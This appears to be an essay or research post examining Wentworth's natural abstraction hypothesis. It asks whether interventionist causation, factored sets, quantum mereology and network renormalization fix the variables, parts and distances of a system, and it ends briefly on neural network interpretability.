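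An interventionist can reply that the answer to a causal question doesn't depend on our choice to ask it. Once someone asks about heart disease, facts about the body determine whether total cholesterol has a definite effect on it. Physics also explains why creatures of our size can control the pressure of a gas but not some arbitrary function of its molecules. This reply seems right, and it makes the criteria far from arbitrary. But it supports agreement only between observers who ask about similar effects and have similar powers to intervene, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to cover a much wider variety of minds.

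Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism doesn't constrain variables enough even for human science. Under the theory, anything that can take at least two values counts as a variable. She concentrates on proportionality, which interventionists use to explain why a general cause can be better than a detailed one. In the standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet paint chip. "Red or not red" seems a better cause than the exact shade, because many changes of shade make no difference to the pecking.

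But a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan is just as proportional as "red or not red", because every change in it changes whether the pigeon pecks. Franklin-Hall then considers also requiring that the values cover all the possibilities, and argues that this goes too far, because it favours causes so general that they explain almost nothing. In the extreme, the variable that best matches the pecking is whether conditions are such as to make the pigeon peck.

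McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends proportionality by asking which possibilities are relevant. If the chip could have been any colour, a variable with only the values scarlet and cyan omits most of the possibilities and doesn't qualify. If the chip came from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable does qualify. This handles the paint chip case, but it adds another input, the range of alternatives. That range depends on the speaker's context when the claim is a general one about pigeons and colours, rather than being settled by the facts about a real factory.

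We could also accept that causal claims are relative to a list of variables. If a perfect thermostat replaces the shed's constant heater, cold weather cools the shed but also makes the heater work harder, and the two effects cancel. If the list contains only the outdoor and indoor temperatures, changing the outdoor temperature never changes the indoor temperature, so it isn't a cause. If we add the heater's output to the list and hold it fixed, the outdoor temperature is a cause of the indoor temperature again.

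If the purpose of causal knowledge is control, it makes more sense to tie the claim that A causes B to a particular list of variables than to say that A causes B outright because some list reveals it. Someone could believe the outright claim without knowing that the heater's output must be held fixed, and would then have a true causal belief that was no use for controlling the shed. Another reason to tie the claim to the list is that an intervention comes from outside the system it changes. The universe as a whole has no outside, so someone has to draw a boundary around the system. Once the boundary is drawn, what responds to what is objective.

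This is a sensible account of everyday and scientific talk about causes, but it fits badly with a definition of natural summaries that starts from a single causal graph of the whole world, as Wentworth's first definition does. A defender of that definition could drop the word "causal" and ask only for the graph of dependence that physical law imposes, but then the variables have to come from physics.

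### What can a machine recover?

Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to find the variables in raw data such as pixels. It assumes that a few hidden variables produced the data through an unknown mixing. An identifiability theorem states how much the data determine about those hidden variables.

In Spirtes's particle example, suppose an analyst sees only U and V and doesn't know how they depend on the particles. In passive data U and V each have a variance of 5, and the two positions explain these data no better than their rescaled sum and difference do. Then someone shakes the first particle, doubling the standard deviation of its position. The variances of U and V rise to 17 and 8. A combination of U and V keeps its old variance only if the first particle contributes nothing to it, and the only such combination, up to scale, is 2V − U, which equals 3P2. The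 only combination independent of that one, again up to scale, is 2U − V, which equals 3P1. The analyst can therefore recover both positions from one intervention, except for their order, sign and units.

Hidden variables are harder to identify when they influence each other. Suppose an analyst sees two unknown mixtures of the shed's temperatures, and someone varies the heater's dial independently of the weather. A is the only combination whose variance stays the same, and C is the only combination independent of A. If a thermostat controls the shed instead, B is the combination independent of A. The same procedure therefore yields C with the dial and B with the thermostat.

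The analyst could also interpret the dial as adding noise to some variable that A still influences. Then B, C and every other mixture B + kA remain candidates. In linear models generally, perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, can identify the variables up to order and scale. Softer interventions, which leave some of the old influence in place, can leave a variable mixed with its causes. When the mixing is nonlinear, identifying the variables requires more interventions or stronger assumptions.

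In each case the analyst must assume that an intervention acted on one hidden variable, and as in the shed example, whether it did depends on which variables are on the list. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that causal representation learning presupposes that some models fit the passive data and still get interventions wrong. Their circularity result rules this out without an independent account of which actions count as interventions. A learner could discover the variables that a set of devices controls separately, but a learner with different devices might discover different variables.

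Some methods look for coarse variables with less help. A 2016 study by Chalupka, Bischoff, Perona and Eberhardt, listed on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, applied one such method to detailed measurements of wind and sea surface temperature across the equatorial Pacific. El Niño and La Niña emerged as states of the learned variables, although the method had no record of past occurrences. Clustering the temperature maps alone did not reveal El Niño, and neither did clustering the wind and temperature maps together. The method succeeded because it grouped patterns by how wind and temperature were related. This is encouraging evidence that such methods can recover from data the summaries scientists already use, but the researchers had chosen to relate wind and temperature.

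### Factored sets

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets doesn't require a preferred list of variables. It starts with a finite set of possible states and counts every way of sorting them into classes as a variable. A factorisation is a collection of these variables, called factors, for which each combination of values picks out exactly one state, as a row and a column pick out one square of a chessboard. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if the first variable's history is part of the second's. If two variables' histories don't overlap, the two variables are independent whenever the factors are.

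In a version of the shed with finitely many temperatures, the factors could be the weather and the heater setting. The history of A is the weather, the history of C is the heater setting, and the history of B is both. So A comes before B, while A and C are unrelated. Both of the earlier graphs are correct, so there is no need to choose between them.

We can also use the theory to infer an order in time from probabilities. Suppose X and Y are the bits at the two ends of a noisy line, and we don't know which end sent the message. X equals 1 in 30% of cases, and the bits differ 10% of the time whatever the value of X. They differ 21% of the time when Y is 1, but only 5% of the time when Y is 0. If X and Y are the only variables in the list, a graph with an arrow in either direction can fit these figures.

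Let Z record whether the bits differ. X and Z are independent, so we assume that their histories don't overlap. We can work out X from Y and Z, so every factor in X's history must appear in Y's or Z's. None appears in Z's, so all of them appear in Y's. X therefore comes before Y, which means the sender was at X. The proof relies on Z, the comparison variable that caused trouble for causal graphs.

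The argument assumes that X and Z are independent because of their histories, not because of a numerical coincidence. If the sender had used 0 and 1 equally often, Z would have been independent of Y too. The same reasoning would then also have put Y before X, which is impossible unless the line never makes errors.

Symmetry can leave many factorisations open. The three fair bits of the earlier gas example have eight equally likely states. There are 840 ways to factor these states into three bits, and the factors are independent in every one. The temperature bit T is a factor in only 72. Unequal probabilities rule out many of the alternatives, as they did for the noisy line, but nothing guarantees that exactly one will remain.

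Garrabrant and several collaborators later developed factored space models, which extend the approach to variables at different levels of description. When some variables are exact functions of others, as total cholesterol is of HDL and LDL, an ordinary causal graph may fail to show all the independences in the data. In a factored space, the total's history includes the histories of its components. The central theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given it under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

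With these models, researchers don't have to choose a list of variables, but they still have to choose a set of states and assign probabilities to them. Someone who records only total cholesterol starts with a smaller set of states than someone who measures HDL and LDL separately, and no factorisation of that smaller set can recover the distinction. The models also assume that independent factors underlie the data.

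## Does physics fix how the world divides into parts?

Locality can favour one list of variables over another only if the parts are already fixed. The equations of motion don't always single out the parts, even for a solid block or a box of gas, where they seem obvious.

Hang two identical pendulums side by side and join them with a weak spring. Write x₁ and x₂ for their displacements. For small swings, in suitable units,

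x₁″ = −x₁ − c(x₁ − x₂) and x₂″ = −x₂ − c(x₂ − x₁),

where x″ is an acceleration and c is the stiffness of the spring. Each pendulum's motion depends on the other's. If c = 0.1 and you pull one pendulum aside and let go, it comes almost to rest after five or six swings, by which time the other has all the motion. Then the motion passes back.

Now describe the pair by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

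s″ = −s and d″ = −(1 + 2c)d.

Physicists call these combinations normal modes. The equation for each mode does not contain the other, so each mode oscillates at its own rate and no energy passes between them. The same apparatus can therefore be described as two interacting things or as two independent things.

The equations of motion are simpler for the modes than for the pendulums, so the motion of the pair doesn't support the view most people would take, that the pendulums are the real parts and the modes are a calculating device. A general theory of parts doesn't necessarily support it either. *Behavioral Mereology* (Smithe and Gavranović, 2019) defines a part, roughly, as any aspect of a system whose behaviour follows from the behaviour of the whole, and a mode meets that definition as well as a pendulum does.

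Outside influences don't settle the division either, because different influences pick out different parts. A finger can push one pendulum without touching the other, but shaking the beam from which both hang drives s and leaves d alone. In a crystal, where the modes are sound waves, physicists routinely treat the modes as particles called phonons.

Perhaps the real parts are those that interact least. For larger swings, though, the restoring force is no longer proportional to the displacement, and the energy gains terms in x₁⁴ and x₂⁴. Since

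x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = (s⁴ + 6s²d² + d⁴)/8,

the term in s²d² makes the modes interact. With a weak enough spring, the modes interact less than the pendulums when the swings are small, and more when they are large. Under this rule, the parts of the apparatus would depend on how hard someone had pushed it.

### Entanglement depends on the division

The choice of parts matters more in quantum theory, because it affects whether a state counts as entangled. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, reads 0 or 1 when measured. The state of two qubits gives an amplitude to each of the readings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that reading. The possible states are vectors in a Hilbert space, which here has four dimensions. A factorisation splits this space into one space for each part, in this case two spaces of two dimensions.

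Let a, b, c and d be the four amplitudes, in that order. If ad = bc, each part has a definite state of its own, and physicists call the whole a product state. Otherwise the parts are entangled. The best-known entangled state is a Bell state with amplitude 1/√2 for both 00 and 11, so ad is ½ and bc is zero.

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced* (2004), redescribe the same pair. The qubits agree in two of the four Bell states and differ in the other two. Each kind has one state with a plus sign between its two terms and one with a minus sign. So we can take "agree or differ" as one part and "plus or minus" as the other. Each Bell state then has a definite value for both parts, which makes it a product state. The table applies the test ad = bc under both factorisations, with the new amplitudes in the order agree-plus, agree-minus, differ-plus,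 differ-minus.

| State | Amplitudes for the two qubits | Entangled? | Amplitudes for agreement and sign | Entangled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell state | 1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2 | Yes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Equal mix of 00 and 10 | 1/√2, 0, 1/√2, 0 | No | ½, ½, ½, −½ | Yes |
| 00 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | 1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0 | No |

Zanardi and colleagues write that states such as 00 become entangled under the new factorisation. The last row shows that this is a slip, but the middle row shows that their general point is right. Liu and Sun go further in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure*. They show that any state of a system is a product state under some factorisation, unless the number of dimensions is prime.

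Zanardi and colleagues conclude that the division into parts comes from what experimenters can do. A set of operations defines a part if experimenters can control them, if they don't interfere with the operations on other parts, and if the operations on all the parts together generate every operation on the system. With electron spins in quantum dots, for instance, it can be easier to control the interaction between two spins than to control one spin alone. Joint properties, such as whether the two spins agree, can then count as the parts just as well as the individual spins can. An experimenter who can tune the interactions can switch from one division to another. The criterion remains in use, for example in *Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025).

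Like the interventionist criteria for causal variables, this makes the division depend on what people can control. Like those criteria, it also can't be applied to the universe as a whole, because there is no laboratory outside the universe.

### Can energy levels determine the parts?

Some physicists have therefore tried to derive the parts from the dynamics alone. In quantum theory, the Hamiltonian, the operator that represents energy, determines how states change. Without a given factorisation or preferred set of axes for Hilbert space, Hamiltonians differ only in their spectrum, the list of energy levels. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) ask in *Locality from the Spectrum* whether that list is enough to recover the parts.

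They need a standard for a good factorisation, and they choose locality. In the weakest version, each term of the Hamiltonian involves at most a small number of parts, say two. Any two parts may interact, so this version doesn't refer to space. Stricter versions allow interactions only between neighbours on a line or a grid.

Most spectra can't be produced exactly by a two-body Hamiltonian. For ten qubits, such a Hamiltonian has three adjustable numbers for each qubit and nine for each of the 45 pairs, for a total of 30 + 405 = 435, apart from a constant that shifts every level equally. But ten qubits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energy levels, and varying 435 numbers can't produce every list of 1,024 levels, just as a smooth curve can't pass through every point in a room. For twenty qubits, there are 1,770 adjustable numbers and more than a million levels.

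The argument concerns exactly local descriptions, but Cotler and colleagues tentatively suggested that even approximately local ones would be rare. However, *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024) cites the same team's earlier result that two-body Hamiltonians can match the spectra of random matrices with an error that shrinks exponentially as the system grows. Tiny errors in the energy levels affect the evolution only after a very long time, so a Hamiltonian doesn't have to be very special to have a description that is local for practical purposes.

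A Hamiltonian that has one local description might also have another, with different parts. Cotler and colleagues call two local descriptions dual if they differ by more than the names of the parts, the choice of axes within each part, and a mathematical reflection that makes no physical difference. They prove that, for a fixed number of parts and a fixed kind of locality, one suitable Hamiltonian with no duals would be enough to show that almost all such Hamiltonians have none. "Almost all" means that a randomly chosen one would have a dual with probability zero.

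Cotler and colleagues then searched for examples by computer. They established, up to numerical error, that almost all two-body Hamiltonians on ten qubits have only finitely many duals, but not that they have none. Their evidence that duals are absent comes from a much narrower class, short chains with the same interaction between every pair of neighbours. In 1,000 trials, each with a random Hamiltonian and a random starting point, the search always led back to the original description or a trivial variant. Such a search could miss a dual, though it's unlikely to keep missing a common one. They expect uniqueness to hold for larger finite systems but haven't proved it, and their theorems don't cover infinite-dimensional systems.

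One exception is the Ising chain, a standard model of a magnet in which each two-valued spin in a row interacts with its neighbours and with an external field. We can describe the chain by its spins or by whether each pair of neighbours agrees. Apart from some terms at the ends, the Hamiltonian has the same form in both descriptions, with the strengths of the field and the interaction exchanged. But to change one agreement without changing any other, you have to flip every spin on one side of it. An operation on a single part in one description can therefore involve half the chain in the other.

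This is like the list of differences between neighbouring particles that caused trouble for Wentworth's appeal to locality, except that here the dynamics are local in both descriptions, so locality gives no reason to prefer the spins to the agreements. Almost all Hamiltonians have no duals, but that may not help much, since the exceptions include some of the models that physicists study most. Those models are exceptional because they are simple and symmetric, and the actual laws of physics are not chosen at random either.

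### Carroll and Singh's search for classical parts

A stricter standard might exclude the unwanted descriptions. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, look for the factorisation in which one part behaves most like an ordinary classical object. Such an object should have states that stay nearly unentangled with its surroundings and change predictably. Choosing the factorisation with the weakest interaction wouldn't give familiar objects, because that factorisation follows the energy levels, according to a theorem they cite by the physicist Max Tegmark.

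The calculation starts with the Hamiltonian and the dimensions of the system and its environment. It then repeats five steps for each possible factorisation.

1. Find the quantity that the interaction disturbs least, among those formed by multiplying a quantity of the system by one of the environment. The system's half of this product is the candidate for something like position, which the environment can monitor without changing it.
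2. Construct a set of starting states. In each one, the system has a nearly definite value of the candidate quantity, and the environment is in an even mixture of its own possible values, ready to record.
3. Calculate how fast two kinds of entropy begin to grow. One measures the entanglement between system and environment, and the other measures how far the candidate quantity spreads over different values.
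4. Take the larger of the two growth rates and average it over the starting states. This is the factorisation's score.
5. Compare the scores of all the factorisations and keep the one with the lowest.

The reason for using nearly definite values comes from a formula for the early growth of entanglement. If the interaction has strength λ and is the product of a system quantity A and an environment quantity B, the entanglement after a short time t is approximately

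2λ²t² · Var(A) · Var(B),

where Var measures the spread of a quantity in the starting state. A system with a definite value of A has no spread, so even a strong interaction produces no entanglement at this order. This is why objects with well-defined positions can interact constantly with air and light and still behave classically.

Carroll and Singh tested the method on two oscillators coupled through their positions, the quantum version of the two pendulums. They began with the usual factorisation and moved away from it in random steps. The usual factorisation had the lowest score. After large steps, the scores rose quickly to the level typical of an arbitrary factorisation.

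But they considered only factorisations in which the interaction dominates, and they note that this excludes the division into normal modes, which decouples the oscillators completely. The normal modes don't interact, so entanglement never grows and every quantity passes the first step equally well. We can therefore choose the energy of a mode, which is constant and never spreads, and this gives the normal modes a perfect score of zero. The test shows that the usual factorisation is better than the others sampled around it, but without the restriction the normal modes would score better.

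The restriction is sensible because Carroll and Singh want objects that an environment monitors, and nothing monitors an isolated mode. But the Hamiltonian doesn't supply this requirement, which is about what makes an object useful. They say openly that by the best factorisation they mean the most useful one for a classical description. They also set the sizes of the parts in advance and leave it to later work to check how well the result survives small changes. They expect it to survive because real objects leave many copies of the same information in their surroundings, an idea known as quantum Darwinism.

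### Stoica's argument

Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, argues that no rule can fix how the world divides into parts if its only inputs are the Hamiltonian and the state vector.

Such a rule can't depend on how we label the axes of Hilbert space, so if we rotate both the state and the Hamiltonian, the division must rotate with them. The passage of time is one such rotation. Advancing the world by an hour turns the state at noon into the state at one o'clock and leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. The rule's division at one o'clock must therefore be the noon division after the same rotation. Because the state and the division rotate together, every relation between them stays the same. If two parts were unentangled at noon, the corresponding parts are unentangled at one o'clock and at every other time.

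Entanglement changes over time. Suppose two qubits are in the state 00 at noon and in a Bell state at one o'clock. A rule that picks a division in which the present state is a product state could pick the two qubits at noon, but at one o'clock it would have to pick a different division, such as one into whether the qubits' values agree and the relative sign between the terms. We could keep the noon division for the whole hour, as physicists do in practice, but the Hamiltonian and the one o'clock state would not single it out.

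Time evolution is only one of many rotations that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged. *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (Stoica, 2026) gives a general count. For ten qubits with distinct energy levels, the rotations that preserve the Hamiltonian form a family with 1,024 parameters, while those that preserve a given division into qubits have only 31. The Hamiltonian therefore looks exactly the same in a family of different divisions with at least 993 parameters.

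This doesn't contradict Cotler and colleagues, who count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. On their definition, only the form of the laws can be unique, meaning how many parts there are and which of them interact. Stoica asks which division is the actual one. For any two different divisions, some state is entangled in one but not in the other, so they are not equivalent for Stoica's purposes.

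In December 2025, Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio offered a counterexample in the form of a method that yields a unique division. As Stoica describes it, they first use the Hamiltonian and the current state to give every other state vector an address. This works if the energy levels are distinct and the current state has a nonzero component at each level. They then specify how entangled each part must be in the state at each address. At most one division fits a complete list of these specifications.

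Stoica accepts that the division is unique, but objects that the list is an extra input. One could equally claim to derive the electron's mass by writing its value into the theory. The problem with time also returns, because entanglement never changes if the list stays the same. To let entanglement change, someone has to revise the list in step with the evolution or declare one moment special. I think the objection succeeds, because a complete list of every state's entanglement is the division in another form.

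A defender who holds that only relations within the whole of history matter could count the noon and one o'clock versions as the same world, because moving all of history an hour later changes no relation between events. That deals with the passage of time but not with the other rotations, most of which shift the energy levels' phases by unrelated amounts. The same state vector then represents a different history, under the same laws, relative to the rotated division. Stoica writes that one vector would equally represent the past, the future and "alternative realities". In *What makes you an observer?* (2025), Stoica concludes that a theory has to specify a set of preferred observables in addition to the state.

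Stoica thinks a weaker programme might survive, one that tries to recover some features of the laws rather than everything about the world. The result of Cotler and colleagues belongs to that programme.

### Is locality derived or assumed?

These results mostly support treating locality as an extra physical fact. Ordinary quantum theory already does this by specifying, in addition to the Hamiltonian and the state, which operators represent the positions of particles or which belong to each region of space. Attempts to do without that information impose locality or classical behaviour as a standard, and the dynamics then determine at most which divisions meet it.

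Cotler and colleagues suggest why we use a local division. If an observer occupied a few parts of a randomly chosen division, the interactions would quickly spread the observer over the whole system, so perhaps only local divisions can contain lasting observers. This explains why observers would find themselves in a world with local parts, but it assumes that observers exist, and it gives no way to choose between two dual descriptions that are both local.

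An extra fact may be enough for Wentworth's purposes. Nobody derives the masses of particles from pure logic either, and we don't conclude that observers choose them. The evidence that influences spread through space is overwhelming, and a mind that ignored it would predict badly. Stoica's argument is also less of a problem here than in the foundations of quantum theory. All divisions related by rotations that preserve the Hamiltonian have laws of the same form, with the same kinds of parts and the same neighbours. Two observers who can meet and compare observations already share one of these divisions, so the others give them no reason to use different variables.

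Dualities and normal modes are a more serious difficulty because they give the same dynamics two different forms, each of which can be better for some purposes. An engineer needs a bridge's modes to predict whether it will resonate in the wind, but needs its parts in space to find a cracked beam. Both descriptions are correct and follow from the same physics.

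## What does "far away" mean where there is no space?

Observers who agree on the parts of a system can still disagree about which parts are far from which. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what information can survive a long sequence of Markov blankets, but it does not specify which sequence to use. Different sequences through the same system can carry different information.

Suppose a toaster is running steadily in a large kitchen. One sequence of blankets consists of layers of air, each farther from the toaster than the last. The layers get cooler in a predictable way, so someone across the room can estimate the toaster's temperature from the air there. If the toaster is then switched off and the kitchen is sealed and insulated, another sequence of blankets consists of snapshots of the whole room at successive times. The total energy stays the same from one snapshot to the next,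 but once the heat has spread, nobody can tell whether it came from the toaster or the kettle.

In a woven cloth, we can count exactly how much information survives each choice of blankets. Suppose each thread is randomly red or white along its whole length, and start from a patch where ten horizontal threads cross ten vertical ones. The patch contains 20 bits. If the blankets are vertical strips, each to the right of the last, they preserve the colours of the ten horizontal threads but lose those of the vertical threads. Horizontal strips moving down the cloth preserve only the colours of the vertical threads. If the blankets are increasingly large square frames around the patch, every thread crosses every frame, so all 20 bits survive. The theorem holds for all three sequences and gives no reason to prefer one.

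It also describes only the limit of infinitely many blankets, so it misses quantities that matter only nearby, such as a gear's rotation. Suppose three fair bits pass down a long line, each with its own chance of flipping at every step. The table shows how much information about each original bit remains.

| Chance of a flip at each step | Bits left after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
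|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Ten steps away, a good summary contains the second and third bits. A thousand steps away it contains only the third, and in the limit it contains nothing. Because these error rates are so far apart, the summary at least hardly changes over clear ranges of distance. With many bits and evenly spread error rates, the summary would shrink gradually, and someone would have to choose any cut-off. Chan, Lang and Jenner asked which of these cases the real world resembles. Wentworth agreed that the reliance on infinite limits was a problem.

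### Redrawing one variable at a time

To avoid choosing a direction, Wentworth drops the blankets and looks for information that a system stores in many places. In his resampling definition, he repeatedly redraws one variable given all the others and keeps whatever information survives. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, though they usually want the influence of the starting values to disappear quickly.

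One of Wentworth's examples is a large collection of human genomes. If we discard one genome and redraw it, the new one matches the others wherever they all agree. Where 10% of them carry a mutation, the new one has about a 10% chance of carrying it. After many rounds, the common sequence remains, but the information about which person had which mutation is gone.

In the cloth, if we resample the colour of one short piece of thread, the rest of the thread restores it. The colours of both horizontal and vertical threads therefore survive, without anyone having to choose a direction. The general argument is similar. If information passes through a long sequence of blankets that don't overlap, we can work it out from any one of them. Resampling a single variable disturbs at most one blanket, and the others force the new value to agree. So resampling preserves whatever any such sequence would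 carry. Wentworth also argues that, given everything that survives resampling, distant variables are independent whichever sequence defines "distant". His proofs are sketches, and Chan, Lang and Jenner, who formalised the Telephone Theorem, left this result as an informal argument.

The procedure still needs a list of variables, with the problems that brings, and a number of rounds. Suppose we have 10,000 measurements of a stick, each with a typical error of 1 cm. In each round we redraw the length given the measurements, and then the measurements given the length. Each step shifts the result by about 0.1 mm, so the length drifts by about 1.4 mm after 100 rounds and about 14 cm after a million. In a finite system where no combination of values is impossible, enough rounds erase all information about the original values. Wentworth avoids this by considering infinitely many variables, and he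 notes that the answer depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

We must also choose how many variables to redraw at once. Redrawing several together solved the problem of near-copies, but it again requires us to choose a distance. If we redraw one small patch of a gear, the rest of the gear restores its speed. If we redraw the whole gear, only the gears that mesh with it can restore it, and if we redraw the whole gearbox, the speed may be lost. The number of variables we redraw together therefore sets how widely information must spread before we count it, which is much the same as choosing a distance.

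### Building a distance from data

In physics, renormalization usually starts by averaging over neighbours in space. Many systems, such as networks of proteins that bind to each other or of words that occur side by side, have no spatial layout that defines neighbours. Airports do have positions on a map, but two airports on different continents may be more closely connected to each other than either is to a nearby airfield.

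Counting links is a poor substitute for measuring distance in space. If every node has ten links and few of them lead back to nodes already reached, five steps reach more than 70,000 nodes, so almost nothing is far from anything else. In their review *Network Renormalization*, Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2024) write that long-range links and uneven numbers of neighbours "obscure a clear and unique definition of locality". Researchers have tried several alternatives.

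**Correlation.** In *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) recorded 1,485 cells in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while the mouse ran along a virtual track. Physical position was a poor guide to which cells belonged together, because neurons can connect across distances comparable to the half-millimetre field of view. The team instead paired the two cells whose activity was most strongly correlated, added their signals, and repeated this with the remaining cells. Once they had paired all the cells, they paired the pairs, and so on up to groups of 256.

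Their longer account, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), reports that each doubling of group size multiplied the variance of a group's activity by about 2.6. The factor would have been 2 for independent cells and 4 for cells in perfect unison. It stayed nearly constant over two orders of magnitude in group size, which suggests that the correlations have a similar structure at every size. In two more mice the factor was about 2.9 and 3.3, a wider spread than the measurement errors would predict. Another measure, based on how often a whole group is silent, agreed closely across all three animals.

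The groups had little to do with position in the brain. In the first round, 21% of cells paired with their nearest neighbour, but groups of 16 were spread out almost as widely as cells picked at random. Meshulam and colleagues add that there is presumably no single best way to group the cells.

**A hidden circle.** García-Pérez, Boguñá and Serrano (2017), in *Multiscale unfolding of real networks by geometric renormalization*, assume that each node has a position on an unseen circle, and that similar nodes sit close together. Two nodes have a link with probability

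p = 1 / (1 + (d / μκᵢκⱼ)^β),

where d is their distance around the circle, κᵢ and κⱼ are their popularities, μ sets the average number of links and β controls how sharply links favour short distances. They find the positions that make the real network most likely, and then merge consecutive nodes in twos, whether or not the two have a link. Merged nodes get a link if any of their members had one.

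They applied this to six networks, from 1,436 chemicals in human metabolism to 23,748 parts of the internet. After adjusting for the average number of links, which grew with each round, the spread of links across nodes and the frequency of triangles looked much the same at every level. But the result holds only for networks that fit the circle well. The fitted β was 1.001 for the protein network and 1.01 for the network of adjacent words in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to Gabrielli and colleagues, the model stops being geometric at β = 1, so the hidden distances in these two networks may not mean much.

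*Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks* (Villegas, Gili and colleagues, 2022) defines closeness by how quickly something, such as heat, diffuses along the links. Heat starts on one node and flows for a time t. The method merges two nodes when the heat that has passed from one to the other is at least as much as one of them would have kept of its own. A longer t gives larger groups, so t takes the place of a length.

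Distance measured this way can differ sharply from the number of links between nodes. In *Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization*, Guadagnuolo, Nurisso and colleagues (2026) allow a small tolerance in the merging rule, set to 0.001 in some runs. With that tolerance, a hub whose ten neighbours have no other links merges with them by t = 1. Two nodes joined only to each other stay separate until about t = 3.5, although they too are one link apart. With no tolerance, neither group would ever merge, because the heat evens out completely only as t goes to infinity.

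**No distance at all.** *Multiscale network renormalization* (2020), by Garuccio and colleagues, takes a different approach, which works for any grouping of the nodes. It looks for a rule for the probability of a link that keeps its form however anyone merges the nodes. One such rule gives each node a size x and sets the probability of *no* link between two nodes to

exp(−xᵢxⱼ).

If links are independent, the probability of no link between two groups is the product of the no-link probabilities for all pairs. That product is exp(−XY), where X and Y are the total sizes of the groups. A formula for trade between firms would therefore also hold between industries or between countries. This removes the need for geometry, but only because the formula isn't meant to identify the best grouping, and it holds as well for an arbitrary list of firms as for an industry.

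### Do the methods find the same groups?

On a regular lattice, most of the older ways of grouping nodes reduce to the same procedure, as Gabrielli and colleagues point out, but on real networks they can be inconsistent with each other. Guadagnuolo and colleagues compared three newer methods. One uses the hidden circle and another uses diffusion. The third trains a neural network to preserve a summary of how diffusion behaves over all times, and it tends to group nodes with similar structural roles even if they aren't near each other.

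Their test uses a random walker who follows a randomly chosen link at each step. We record only which group the walker enters next. A grouping passes if this record looks like a random walk on the merged network, apart from timing. They prove that a grouping passes exactly when every node is balanced, meaning that it has the same number of links to each group next to its own. The score is the share of balanced nodes in a group, averaged over the groups. These are the results for a network of European roads.

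| Method | What makes nodes close | Score after light merging | Score after heavy merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden circle | Similar inferred positions | About 0.2, with 50–75% fewer nodes | Above 0.8, with 99% fewer |
| Diffusion | Fast flow along links | 0.83, with 33% fewer | 0.77, with 90% fewer |
| Neural network | Similar structural role | About 0.5 | Almost 0 |

The diffusion score dipped to 0.73 in between. When each method had removed three-quarters of the nodes, the hidden circle scored about 0.2 and diffusion scored at least 0.73, so the two methods can't have produced the same groups. The same three patterns appeared in averages over 16 networks, though the ranking varied between individual networks.

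Diffusion did best on average, and it scored perfectly on a Facebook network. But a random walk is a form of diffusion, so the test favours the method that groups nodes by diffusion. Someone who cared more about preserving triangles could reasonably choose a different test and might find that a different method did best. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of distance matters, but much weaker evidence that any one distance is right.

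### Is it circular to read distance off correlations?

Wentworth hypothesises that distant parts of the world share only a little information. If "distant" means "weakly correlated", this could become true by definition. The pairing rule would also produce neighbours from pure noise. Meshulam and colleagues shifted each neuron's recording by a random amount of time, which destroyed the real correlations between cells. The coincidental correlations that remained had a spread of 0.03. If they followed a bell curve, the largest among 1.1 million pairs would be about 0.15, and the rule would make the two cells in that pair the first "neighbours".

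The definition compares only two variables at a time, though, so it can miss dependence among larger groups. If a third bit records whether two independent fair bits differ, no two of the three are correlated. All three therefore count as far apart, even though any two determine the third. Finding that large, distant groups share only a few bits of information would thus be a discovery, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

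In the mouse data, the groups stayed correlated as they grew, and the overall pattern became sharper. Nearly half of the cells, 684, were place cells, which fire only when the mouse is at a particular spot. Meshulam and colleagues tested whether shared information about position explained the pattern, using a simulation in which each cell responded to position just as the real one did, but independently of the other cells. In the language of natural latents, position was a perfect mediator in the simulation. The simulated cells did not reproduce the regular growth in variance, so the real cells must have more in common than position.

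Tests like this avoid circularity because they concern facts that the pairing rule didn't use. The rule uses only simultaneous activity, but larger groups also changed more slowly, in a regular way. The regularities disappeared in the time-shifted data and in a simulated random network of the same size. For the hidden circle, the similarity between levels is weaker evidence, since García-Pérez and colleagues prove that any network that fits their model well must show it. Simulated magnets, epidemics and synchronising oscillators provide stronger evidence, because the fitting procedure used none of these processes, yet they behaved almost identically on the original networks and on shrunken copies with some links removed.

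The pairing rule also recovered the layout of a real space, the virtual track rather than the brain. Place cells tended to pair with cells that fire at nearby points on the track, and after several rounds nearly every group responded to a particular stretch of it. But the experimenters chose the track, and many of the cells that weren't place cells there might be place cells in a different environment. A recording made in that environment could put the same neurons at quite different distances from one another.

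## What are the parts and the distances inside a neural network?

The researchers who recorded the mouse's neurons had to infer from activity which cells belonged together. In an artificial neural network, anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the next ones, can trace every connection and read or overwrite any activation (the number a neuron outputs) during a computation. Even with this access, researchers disagree about whether the network's parts are neurons, directions that span many neurons, whole layers or pieces of the weights, which suggests that a complete causal graph isn't enough to determine a system's parts.

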